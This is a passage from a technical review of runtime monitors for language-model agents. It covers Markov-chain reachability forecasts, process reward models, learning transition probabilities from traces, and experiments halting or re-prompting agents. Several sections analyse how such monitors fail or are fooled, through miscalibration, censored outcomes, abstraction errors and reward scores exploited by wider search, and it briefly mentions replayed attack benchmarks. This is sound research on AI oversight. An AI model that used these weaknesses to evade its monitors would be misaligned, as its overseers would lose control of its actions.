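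Whether the model's output is the probability that a run succeeds depends on the training labels. Xi and colleagues describe a common method that restarts the agent several times after an action and labels the action 1 if any attempt succeeds. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability 0.3, the label is 1 with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. A model trained on such labels would learn to output about 0.94 when a single run has a 0.3 chance of success. Xi and colleagues avoid most of the restarts by comparing predictions at successive steps and correcting them with the final outcome.

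They also train the model on progress, the change in estimated success probability from one step to the next. This change equals the action's quality only if the action's outcome is certain, as they assume. In the bug-fixing example, `write_fix` raises the probability from 0.652 to 0.761 if the patch applies, leaves it unchanged if the patch does not apply, and drops it to 0 after a terminal error. The average change is 0.6 × 0.109 − 0.1 × 0.652 = 0. The agent takes the same action in all three cases, so the changes differ only by chance.

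Xi and colleagues tested the scores by using them to guide a search. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, with a small language model, eight retained candidates and eight expansions of each, their model reached 76.0, compared with 54.5 for a model trained on success probability alone and 57.0 for an outcome reward model. With an even smaller language model, the outcome reward model's result fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the search widened. A wider search gives the agent more chances to find actions whose scores are too high. This is more of a risk when the score is used to select actions than when it is used only for monitoring.

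A different score comes almost free from training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare how likely an action is under the language model after reinforcement learning and under the reference model from before it. They prove that, for an optimally trained model,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = β · log(π(*a*|*s*) / π_ref(*a*|*s*)),

where π and π_ref are the two models' probabilities, β is the strength of the penalty that keeps them close in training, and *A* is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the average choice in that state. The result holds for random tool outcomes too. If training raised an action's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, its advantage is β · log 2, or about 0.69β.

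Oh and colleagues report that this score predicted the success or failure of whole runs better than trained PRMs and a proprietary language model acting as judge. They chose the best way of combining the step scores separately for each task, which probably inflates the result. The score also rates the agent's choice without accounting for the situation, so an agent that makes the best available choice in a hopeless state gets a good advantage score, even though a monitor should still warn.

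Combining step scores brings back the problem of aggregation. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which scores agents that analyse data, describes the sum and the mean as typical ways to combine them. A sum of positive scores grows with the length of the run, and a mean can hide a disastrous step. For example, a run with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0 averages 0.81, which is higher than the average for a run with ten steps at 0.8.

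For a monitor, developers can instead train directly on the final outcome. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) argues that copying a failure label onto every earlier step is too coarse, because failed runs often begin with valid steps that also occur in successful ones. It labels the first critical error that the agent never corrects. The objection is right if the monitor is meant to find the mistake. Copied labels do less harm if it is meant to forecast the outcome, because a model trained on successful and failed runs with the same opening can learn what proportion of them fail. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human labels for individual steps, which developers can use to check scores meant to find mistakes.

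*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) turns such a score into a monitor for coding agents. It adds small prediction heads to a language model, trains them on the agent's runs, and converts the raw score into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to observed outcomes. An operator can then read the number much like a reachability probability. But the learned score estimates only the outcome it was trained to predict, whereas an engineer can query a Markov model about a new label or a smaller budget.

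### Tests on the same traces

No published experiment appears to run a Markov-chain monitor and a learned reward model on the same agents and compare their warnings. ProbGuard includes a comparison with REDriver, but REDriver is a monitor for driving rules, not a learned reward model.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *PrefixGuard*. On traces from four agent benchmarks, they trained a small recurrent neural network to predict failure within a chosen number of steps. From the same learned events, they built a finite automaton with an estimated risk for each state. The automata averaged 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark, and kept 90.9 per cent of the network's score for ranking risky moments above safe ones. A neural network without the conversion into events did slightly better still. These results suggest that a compact state model need not lose much accuracy.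 But the automaton has no transition probabilities and does not compute reachability, and the network predicts failure rather than acting as a PRM.

Because the automaton's states are explicit, Huang and colleagues could also add five rules about retail orders without retraining it. They found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. A reward based on the benchmark's verdict would have given those 21 runs the full reward value. The researchers checked every violation against the original trace, because the automaton can join pieces of different runs into paths that no agent took.

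It is unclear how much of the 90.9 per cent reflects the run itself rather than the difficulty of its task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a predictor can look accurate merely by recognising hard tasks. They use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In their example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. If each run's risk score is its task's failure rate, the AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within each task.

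Within tasks, the early signal was weak for every type of monitor they tested. An automaton-based predictor reached an AUROC of 0.507 after one turn, and a released monitor with hand-designed features reached 0.49 to 0.52 after one step. Linear probes of the language model's internal states averaged about 0.51. The signal grew later in the run and was stronger for weaker agents. In replays of recorded runs under fixed token budgets, stopping runs early helped only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. They did not test a PRM, which might do better. If it does not, the choice between target sets and rewards matters little in the first few steps of a run, because the trace does not yet contain much information that either could use.

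## Learning the model from traces

The transition probabilities in the bug-fixing example are invented, so its 0.652 chance of success is exact. A real monitor has to estimate these probabilities from logged runs. It first sorts snapshots into abstract states using a rule, then counts how often runs moved from one state to another. Both steps introduce errors, and collecting more traces reduces only the errors from the second step.

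### Sorting snapshots into states

ProbGuard's states come from the predicates in the safety property. TriCEGAR learns its states from the log. Koohestani and colleagues start with all snapshots in one group and keep splitting it with yes-or-no tests on single variables. For a number such as a step count, the tests compare it with thresholds taken from the observed values. For a flag, the test is whether it is true, and for a collection, whether it is empty or how large it is. The procedure picks the test with the highest information gain, which measures how much a test reduces the uncertainty about the agent's next tool call:

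IG = *H*(*B*) − Σ (|*B*ᵢ|/|*B*|) · *H*(*B*ᵢ), with *H*(*B*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) · log₂ *p*(*a*).

Here *B* is the group before the split, the *B*ᵢ are the two groups after it, and *p*(*a*) is the share of snapshots in a group whose next call is *a*. Suppose 50 of 100 snapshots precede `run_tests` and 50 precede `write_fix`, so *H*(*B*) is 1 bit. If the test "a patch is applied" produces one group with 45 `run_tests` and 5 `write_fix`, and another with 5 `run_tests` and 45 `write_fix`, each group has an entropy of 0.469 bits and the gain is 0.531 bits. A test that leaves both groups evenly mixed has a gain of 0. Splitting stops when no test reaches a minimum gain.

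The appendix's version of the procedure can split on each variable only once per branch. If the tree splits on a step counter at 30, a second split at 50 is not possible further down that branch, even if it would be useful.

TraceToChain (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*) builds the model's states by clustering the steps of agent runs. It first turns each step into a list of numbers, using either simple features (tool type, retry flag, error code) or a neural network that encodes the agent's reasoning text. Ward's method then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters. The number of clusters is chosen by silhouette score, which is high when steps lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. The clusters typically become states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and success and failure are added as absorbing states. Steps in the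 same cluster have similar representations, but their chances of success may differ. For example, with the simple features, an agent's first and twentieth retry can fall in the same state.

Koohestani and colleagues plan to correct poor abstractions with counterexample-guided refinement. When the model violates a property, the model checker returns a path through the abstract states as evidence. The monitor searches an index of the logged runs for this path. If no run supports it, the monitor treats the path as spurious and splits the abstract state where the path first departs from the log. The method is harder to apply to probabilities because the evidence usually consists of many paths. The prototype builds only the initial tree.

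The planned check cannot distinguish an artefact from a rare event. A Markov model is useful partly because it joins pieces of different logged runs into new ones, some of which could really happen. Koohestani and colleagues therefore use the check to decide where to refine the model, and claim no guarantee about unobserved runs. The new splits would again depend on the next tool call, so they would still not separate successes from failures if the agent does the same thing in both.

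### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

TriCEGAR uses the raw frequencies, so a transition that never appears in the log has a probability of 0. Koohestani and colleagues chose this so that the model contains only observed behaviour, which suits detecting unusual runs. It is risky for forecasting failure, because if the log contains no transition into a failure state, the model checker's graph search assigns failure a probability of 0 and no threshold will trigger a warning.

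Laplace smoothing avoids these zeros by adding a small number, usually 1, to every count. Wang and colleagues apply it only to transitions that a domain expert has not ruled out. A crashed car cannot go on to reach its destination, for instance, so that transition keeps a probability of 0. For a valid transition from *s* to *s*′, the estimate is

*P*(*s*′ | *s*) = (*n*(*s*, *s*′) + 1) / (*n*(*s*) + *k*(*s*)),

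where *n*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of observed transitions, *n*(*s*) is the number of observed exits from *s* (including returns to *s*), and *k*(*s*) is the number of valid successors.

Suppose a state has four valid successors, one of them a failure, and the log records 30 visits to the state, none of which led to the failure. The raw estimate of the failure probability is 0, and the smoothed estimate is 1/34, or 2.9 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 per cent, which is the failure rate at which 30 visits would all pass without a failure only 5 per cent of the time.

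| Visits, all without failure | Raw estimate | Smoothed estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.033% | 0.10% |

The raw estimate is the same in every row, although 3,000 visits without a failure are much better evidence than 30. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent, a log of 30 visits has a 55 per cent chance of containing no failures.

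The smoothed estimate is more sensible, but it depends on the number of valid successors as well as on the data. If a state has 16 valid successors and all 30 visits led to the same one, smoothing gives 15/46 of the probability, about a third, to transitions that nobody has observed. An expert who rules out more transitions makes the estimates more accurate, as long as those transitions are impossible.

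ProbGuard's published description is also unclear about whether the model includes unsafe states that no trace has visited. The text defines the states as all combinations of predicate values, but the printed algorithm includes only states that appear in the traces. Under the algorithm's definition, an unvisited unsafe state would be missing from the model, so smoothing could not give it any probability. The released code may show which definition ProbGuard uses.

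### Small errors that grow

An agent may pass through the same state many times in a run. If it visits the state above 20 times, the smoothed estimate of 2.9 per cent gives it a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once. The raw estimate gives 0 and the upper bound gives 86 per cent, so thirty visits without a failure barely constrain the forecast for a long run.

How much an error grows depends on the chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for the effect of a small change in one row of the transition matrix, which is roughly the expected number of visits to the changed state times the change in the probability of success after a visit. In the bug-fixing example, an agent that always writes fixes visits *Explore* 2.17 times on average. If one percentage point of `write_fix` outcomes moves from a working patch to a terminal error, the probability of success after each visit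 falls by 0.01 × 0.761, so the overall probability of success falls by about 1.65 percentage points.

The agent that polls a build job is far more sensitive to estimation errors. If we estimate the probability of failure per poll from the log as 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the computed chance of eventual success falls from 0.75 to 0.60, an error 1,500 times as large as the one in the estimate.

### How many traces are enough

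An operator can estimate a single probability without a Markov model by running the agent repeatedly and counting the successes. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, 185 runs are enough. With 30 runs, the error bound rises to 0.25 at the same confidence.

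A guarantee of this form is called probably approximately correct (PAC). Wang and colleagues want one for the probabilities computed from the learned chain, so they have to account for the growth of errors. They adapt a stopping rule from earlier work on learning Markov chains, which requires every state *s* to have at least

*n*(*s*) ≥ (1.1 · *B*)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (|1/2 − *p*| − 2ε/3)²]

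observed exits. Here *p* is the observed frequency of a transition from *s*, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. The conditioning number *B* limits how much an error in a transition probability can grow in the final result. Because the formula squares *B*, a chain with ten times the conditioning number needs a hundred times as many samples.

The rule should use the transition that needs the most samples, as the proof in the appendix does. The formula in the main text uses the transition whose frequency is furthest from 1/2, which usually needs the fewest. At an error of 0.1, the formula can give only about a quarter of the samples required.

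For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, Wang and colleagues report the following requirements:

| Domain | Conditioning number | Traces required |
|---|---|---|
| Household agents, with smoothing | 1.0 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 |
| Driving, without smoothing | 10⁷ to 10⁸ (measured with smoothing) | 185 to 1,016 |

Household tasks move forward through steps such as picking up an object and opening a cupboard, which keeps the conditioning number moderate. But the upper figure of 100,000 traces is hard to reconcile with the formula. For a conditioning number of 481, the formula requires at least 15 million exits from every state, an average of more than 150 per trace. The worst household model may therefore need many more than 100,000 traces.

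The driving model resembles the polling example, because the car stays in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9 per cent at each step. Smoothing would require an impractical number of traces, so Wang and colleagues use raw frequencies for driving. This weakens the guarantee, which now covers only the reachability probability that the monitor checks. Without smoothing, transitions that never appear in the traces also get a probability of zero.

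Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per scenario in their experiments, well below all of these figures. They acknowledge this and treat the experiments as a test of whether the warnings are useful in practice. The computed probabilities may still be far from the true ones, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 may behave as if its threshold were 0.5.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

The guarantee assumes that the agent follows some Markov chain on the chosen abstract states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover errors from a poor abstraction, and these can be large.

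Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, but the model has only one working state for both. At each step, an easy task succeeds with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.05, and both kinds fail with probability 0.1. With unlimited data, the fitted chain has a success probability of 0.14 per step and a failure probability of 0.10, which gives an eventual success probability of 0.583. This is correct at the start of a run. But if the task is still running after ten steps, it is almost certainly hard, and its real chance of success is about 0.33. The chain still gives 0.583 because the working state doesn't record how many steps have passed.

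*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests for such problems. The first compares the fitted chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the current state and the one before it. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) rewards a model for making the log more likely and penalises it for each free parameter. The test uses the difference

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the first-order and second-order chains, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their numbers of parameters. A positive Δ favours the ordinary chain.

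The second test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to compare the distribution of the number of steps in successful runs with the distribution that the chain predicts. It could detect the mixture of easy and hard tasks, because the fitted chain predicts that 24 per cent of successes come at the first step, but the real share is 47 per cent.

The two tests complemented each other on artificial logs. Both accepted all 30 logs generated by a first-order chain. The AIC test rejected all 15 logs from a second-order chain, while the KS test rejected none. The program therefore accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

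Passing the AIC test is weak evidence that a first-order chain is adequate when the log is small. With five clusters, a first-order chain has 30 free parameters and a second-order chain has up to 150, so AIC prefers the second-order chain only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. In a log of 30 runs with ten steps each, that means making the average step about 1.5 times as likely. The test also adds only one extra step of history, so it may miss an agent whose chance of success declines slowly over twenty failed edits.

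### Checking forecasts on new runs

A more direct test is to fit the chain to some runs and compare its forecasts with the outcomes of other runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does this in seven controlled settings named after agent frameworks such as ReAct and AutoGPT. In each setting, a known absorbing chain generated 400 traces with some noise in the features, and about 5 per cent of the traces stopped before reaching an outcome. The program fitted a chain to 200 traces and predicted what share of the other 200 would succeed within each number of steps up to 50. The largest error in any setting was 0.053, and the median of the seven settings' largest errors was 0.048.

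These errors are about as small as the test could show. With 200 runs and a true success probability of 0.4, the observed share has a standard error of 0.035, so chance could explain much of the difference. The result supports the program's clustering and counting. As the paper points out, it provides no evidence that real agents behave like Markov chains, because a Markov chain generated every trace. The paper leaves the raw traces of the software benchmark SWE-bench and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench for later, because they need stable definitions of each step's features.

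Real traces provide some evidence that a small set of states captures useful information. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recovered finite-state machines from eight datasets, in which agents used only 6 to 42 different actions. Knowing the machine's current state improved predictions of the next step, and a monitor based on the machines could flag failing runs of the coding agent SWE-agent before they ended. But RPNI, a standard algorithm for learning such machines, overfitted badly. States can also be useful without satisfying the Markov assumption, so these results do not validate reachability probabilities.

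### Runs that stop before an outcome

A step limit leaves some runs without a success or failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that such runs can make the exit probabilities too low. For a true Markov chain, however, a fixed limit need not cause bias. The three-state coding agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues. If 100 runs are limited to two steps each, they contain on average 160 steps and 48 successes. The estimated success probability is then 48/160 = 0.3, which is correct even though an average of 36 runs have no outcome.

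The bias is serious when an operator stops runs because they are going badly. Suppose 100 runs reach a "retry" state, from which 40 would succeed and 60 would fail. If the operator stops 30 of those 60 early and the log records no outcome for them, the estimated success probability is 40/70, or 57 per cent, instead of 40 per cent.

A runtime monitor that halts risky runs prevents their outcomes from appearing in its own training data. If its model is relearned only from the runs it allowed to finish, the model may underestimate the probability of failure, and the monitor may stop intervening. Recording "halted by the monitor" as a separate outcome would at least show which runs have unknown outcomes. Where a failure would do no lasting harm, letting a random sample of flagged runs continue would supply some of the missing outcomes.

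### When the agent changes

The counts also become outdated when a developer changes the language model, the prompts or the tools. ProbGuard collects its traces before deployment and does not update them. TriCEGAR adds new traces and periodically rebuilds its model, but it keeps the old traces, so its estimates can adapt slowly. Suppose a state has 1,000 visits with a failure rate of 10 per cent, and a new language model raises the rate to 30 per cent. After 100 more visits, with 30 failures, the pooled estimate is only 130/1,100, or 11.8 per cent.

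Discarding old traces would give a more current estimate but leave less data for each state. The last 100 visits alone give an estimate close to 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 9 percentage points. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the log into segments when either the AIC or the KS test fails. If each trace records the versions of the model, prompts and tools, a developer can also divide the log at known changes without waiting for a test to fail.

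### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A monitor can also track the uncertainty in its estimated probabilities. TraceToChain attaches an interval to each one. For a chain with five clusters, 30 visits to a state without a failure give an estimated failure probability of 1/37, or 2.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 9.7 per cent. In the paper's seven sets of traces, the intervals for transitions between unfinished states had a median width of about 0.11 and a maximum width of 0.337.

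A robust Markov model uses intervals for its transition probabilities, and the model checker computes the best and worst results those intervals allow. Suppose the bug-fixing agent always writes fixes, and the probability of a terminal error from `write_fix` is between 0.05 and 0.15. If the probability of a working patch falls as the probability of an error rises, the probability of success is between 0.573 and 0.739. A cautious monitor with a threshold of 0.6 would warn because the lower bound is below the threshold, even though the single estimate of 0.652 is above it.

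*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to systems whose true state the monitor cannot observe. It uses interval hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state randomly produces observations such as noisy sensor readings. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with the observations and the intervals.

Learning starts with very wide probability intervals and narrows them as data arrive. The initial interval is given the weight of a small number of imaginary samples. For example, if a failure probability starts between 0.01 and 0.99 with a weight of five samples, 30 visits without a failure move the bounds to 0.05/35 and 4.95/35, or about 0.1 and 14 per cent. After each round, the program computes the gap between the lowest and highest risk for each trace in a test set, then collects more data around the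 traces with the widest gaps.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data if the model has the right states. They also prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor that knows the true model. A limited number of samples does not guarantee that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals.

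The monitors were tested on simulated aircraft landings, two moving robots and a game of snakes and ladders. On all but one of the benchmarks that could be assessed, the interval-based monitors missed fewer dangerous situations than the ideal monitor at every threshold, and their false alarm rates stayed close to the ideal monitor's. The exception was the game with some state variables removed, where the convergence proof does not apply and the interval model sometimes underestimated the risk.

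The two model-free monitors, which learn risk directly from data, did worse. One used regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction, a method for adding statistical error bounds to forecasts. The comparison somewhat favours the Markov models, because engineers gave them the states and possible transitions, and because the conformal method was designed for systems without random dynamics. The regression monitor was much faster, taking 0.003 milliseconds per forecast on one robot benchmark, compared with 20 milliseconds for the interval model.

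The comparison with ordinary hidden Markov models isolates the effect of the intervals better. On a robot benchmark, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the interval model almost never did. The difference was largest in a test built around rare situations, where the ordinary model sometimes rated high-risk traces as low-risk. Both models were learned from little data about these situations, but the interval model's intervals stayed wide there, so it overestimated the risk.

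On a landing benchmark with 10,760 states, every method produced results far from the ideal monitor's, and learning on one with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. Models of language-model agents usually have far fewer states, but Skurka and colleagues did not test any. Their method also needs someone to supply the correct states, a problem that agent developers have yet to solve.

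## Prototypes and controlled experiments

Skurka and colleagues could compare their monitors with an ideal one because they knew the true model of each simulated system. Nobody has the true Markov model of a language-model agent, so a monitor for such an agent has to be tested on the agent's own runs. AgentGuard and TriCEGAR are prototypes whose published tests mainly show that the software works. ProbGuard has also been tested in experiments that count the outcomes of runs with and without the monitor.

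### Two working prototypes

AgentGuard monitors an agent from outside, like middleware in a web application. Koohestani describes four components. The first turns the agent's raw inputs and outputs into events, each with a state, an action and a next state. The second counts these events and updates the MDP. The third runs the model checker on the updated MDP. The fourth shows the results to a person and can trigger an automatic response when a probability crosses a threshold.

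In the Python prototype, the developer lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and adds a call to `log_transition` to the agent's code. Each call puts an event in a queue. A background thread reads the queue, updates the counts, writes the MDP in the PRISM language and periodically passes it to Storm. The agent doesn't have to wait for the result, so a warning may arrive after the agent has made its next call. Koohestani expects that rechecking the whole model will require a lot of computation for complex agents.

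The demonstration uses RepairAgent, which has 14 tools and already follows a finite-state machine. Its states include "Understand the bug", "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug", as well as the terminal states `Fix_Success` and `Fix_Failed`. RepairAgent is a convenient test case because its own program provides both target sets, so nobody has to derive them from logged variables.

As an example of what the learned model reveals, Koohestani writes that after forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent uses `search_code_base` with probability 75 per cent and `find_similar_api_calls` with probability 25 per cent. Tools are actions in AgentGuard's MDP, so this split describes the agent's strategy. Pmax(success) does not depend on the agent's strategy, so it would be the same if the split were 25/75.

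The paper does not report how many runs the two percentages are based on, and it does not compare any forecast with an actual outcome. The demonstration therefore shows that a developer can connect a repair agent to a model checker, but not that the resulting probabilities are accurate. Researchers could test their accuracy by grouping new runs by predicted chance of success and counting how many in each group end in `Fix_Success`.

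TriCEGAR's test is larger, but it measures anomaly detection instead. Koohestani and colleagues used a simple agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces from random file operations and 1,000 test traces with injected anomalies, such as extreme lengths, unbalanced read/write ratios, and malformed file paths. The prototype detected the length and read/write ratio anomalies, but it also raised many false alarms about the ratio. The paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

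These alarms do not come from the probabilities of success and failure. They come from the likelihood of the run, which is the product of the model's transition probabilities along it:

Pr(run) = ∏ *P*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁).

The monitor takes the logarithm of a run's likelihood and flags the run if the result is too far below the average for past runs. An unlikely run can still succeed. In the bug-fixing example, an agent might write a fix, fail the tests, write another fix and pass. This run has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.072. A run that ends in a terminal error on the first call has a likelihood of 0.1, so the successful run looks more anomalous than the failed one.

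Very long runs are easy to detect because multiplying more probabilities usually gives a lower likelihood. To avoid flagging every long run during execution, Koohestani and colleagues propose comparing runs at fixed lengths, such as after 10, 20 and 30 steps.

They attribute the false alarms about the read/write ratio to abstract states that cover too many different patterns. They expect counterexample-guided refinement to help, but the prototype does not include it yet. The formula may also contribute, because *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability of an outcome after the agent has chosen a tool, so the likelihood leaves out the choice between reading and writing.

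For example, suppose the decision tree tests only whether the agent has written a file yet, which is one of the splits the paper suggests. If every call works, each tool leads from each state to exactly one next state, so every run has a likelihood of 1, whether it contains 25 reads and 25 writes or 49 reads and one write. If the model also included how often the agent picks each tool, as a Markov chain does, the likelihood would depend directly on the ratio of reads to writes.

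### Halting or re-prompting a household agent

ProbGuard's household experiment measures how a monitor affects the outcomes of runs. In the current version of their paper, Wang and colleagues test an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini on simulated tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench. They learn a Markov chain for each task from 30 traces, fewer than their own sample bounds require.

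Below the threshold, ProbGuard either halts the run or re-prompts the agent. The added prompt contains the safety rule, the current abstract state, and the risky transition with its computed probability. The agent remains free to ignore it. The results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | about 0% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 21.87% |
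| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 37.51% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74.49% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 86.98% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38.19% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that no run counts as both unsafe and completed. Wang and colleagues do not state that the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, but the assumption is plausible because the two percentages without a monitor add up to 100.01, as complementary shares such as 13/32 and 19/32 do after rounding. The assumption hardly affects the result for halting at 0.9. If every unsafe run also counted as completed, the share of runs that were neither would rise only from 87 to 90 per cent.

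Halting at 0.9 reduces unsafe runs by 94 per cent, but it does so by stopping almost everything. A fairer comparison is with a program that halts the same share of runs at random before they begin. If the categories are disjoint, the results are:

| Halting threshold | Unsafe, ProbGuard | Unsafe, random | Completed, ProbGuard | Completed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 31.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% |
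| 0.5 | 21.4% | 25.4% | 41.1% | 37.1% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 10.4% | 20.3% | 15.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 10.4% | 7.7% |

ProbGuard does better than random halting at every threshold, so its forecasts contain some information about which runs will be unsafe. But random halting would still produce an 87 per cent reduction at the strictest setting, so most of ProbGuard's 94 per cent reduction comes from how many runs it halts rather than which ones.

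The 0.9 threshold partly explains the high number of halts. Without a monitor, about 59 per cent of runs stay safe. If the initial forecasts are right on average, at most 66 per cent of runs can start with a forecast of 0.9 or higher, because 0.66 × 0.9 is about 0.59. At least 34 per cent of runs would therefore be below the threshold before the agent had done anything.

Some of ProbGuard's advantage over random halting may also come from recognising dangerous tasks. Each chain describes one task, and its forecast in the initial state is roughly the share of that task's recorded runs that stayed safe. A program could halt the tasks with the worst records without observing the current run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found this problem with failure predictors, and Wang and colleagues do not report the within-task results that would rule it out. The experiment also cannot show how the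 monitor would perform on a task with no recorded runs.

Re-prompting at a threshold of 0.9 leads to fewer unsafe runs than halting at 0.5 (14.07 against 21.35 per cent) and more completed runs (47.74 against 41.14 per cent). However, about 38 per cent of the re-prompted runs probably ended in neither outcome.

It is less clear that the probabilities caused the improvement, because the added prompt also reminds the agent of the safety rule. The agent might improve just as much if it received the same reminder at every step or at random steps. Running the experiment with such reminders would separate the effect of the forecast from that of the reminder.

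Wang and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces hand-written rules after each action. ProbGuard used 12.05 per cent fewer tokens on average because it stopped unsafe runs earlier. The results do not include AgentSpec's rates of unsafe and completed runs, so the comparison does not show whether ProbGuard's forecasts make agents safer than AgentSpec's rules do.

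### Warnings before traffic violations

The second set of experiments uses Apollo, an autonomous driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. Wang and colleagues include it to show that ProbGuard needs only a sequence of observed states, whatever program chooses the actions. The results support that claim, but because Apollo is not a language-model agent, they are weak evidence about how predictable such agents are.

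There are seven scenarios in which the simulated car breaks a traffic law or crashes. The researchers measured the time between the first forecast below the threshold and the violation. They compared ProbGuard with the driving monitor REDriver. The table gives the average warning times in seconds for ProbGuard's lowest and highest thresholds and for REDriver's most sensitive setting:

| Scenario | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, 1.2 |
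|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Emergency stop | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Emergency stop | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Emergency stop | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard gave 38.66 seconds of warning but also raised a false alarm in every safe case, so a program that gave a warning at the start of every drive would do at least as well. The false-alarm rate was 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 0 at 0.3.

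The threshold of 0.3 therefore looks like the only usable one of the three. It gave more than six seconds of warning in four scenarios and less than one second in the other three. In scenario 4, the average warning was 0.01 seconds, a tenth of a control cycle. If warnings come in whole cycles, most runs in that scenario had no advance warning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ProbGuard always warned before the violation.

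The false-alarm rate at the 0.3 threshold is also uncertain. The safe traces come from six scenarios, and Wang and colleagues used them to choose the threshold, so they do not test it independently. Even if we treat the scenarios as six independent tests, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### A probability or a distance from violation

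ProbGuard's threshold is a probability, whereas REDriver's is a robustness score, which measures how far the car is from breaking a rule. If the rule requires a gap of at least 5 metres and the gap is 7 metres, the robustness is 2. The score has the units of the variable in the rule, so a threshold of 0.4 could mean 0.4 metres for one rule and 0.4 kilometres per hour for another. At thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, REDriver gave no advance warning in scenarios 1, 2 and 4.

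A probability has the same range for every rule, which helps when monitoring many rules at once, but the threshold is still hard to choose. By the earlier formula for when to continue a run, a threshold of 0.3 is right only if a violation is less than half as bad as a safe drive is good. Hardly anyone would accept this for collisions. Wang and colleagues recommend 0.3 because higher thresholds raised too many false alarms, which suggests that operators should not assume the computed probabilities are accurate.

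They describe the probabilities as well calibrated, but the evidence they give is a pair of forecasts from scenario 3. For a slow car, the chain predicts a collision risk of 47.15 per cent when nothing with priority is ahead and 56.78 per cent when a vehicle with priority is ahead. It makes sense that the second risk is higher, but calibration would also require about 47 per cent of the cars in the first situation to crash.

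The warning times don't show which monitor is better either. ProbGuard at 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver at 1.2 in two scenarios, later in three, and equally early in two. Wang and colleagues took REDriver's thresholds from its original paper and do not report its false-alarm rate on the safe traces. A fair test would compare warning times after adjusting both monitors to the same false-alarm rate.

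Replaying recorded runs makes such comparisons easier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded attacks from the AgentDojo and STAC benchmarks to compare monitors that check temporal rules. In STAC, each call looks harmless, and the violation arises only from the chain of calls. Every monitor receives the same traces, so the language model's randomness cannot cause differences between the results. However, replay cannot show how an agent would react to a warning, so it could not replace the re-prompting experiment.

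### Computing time

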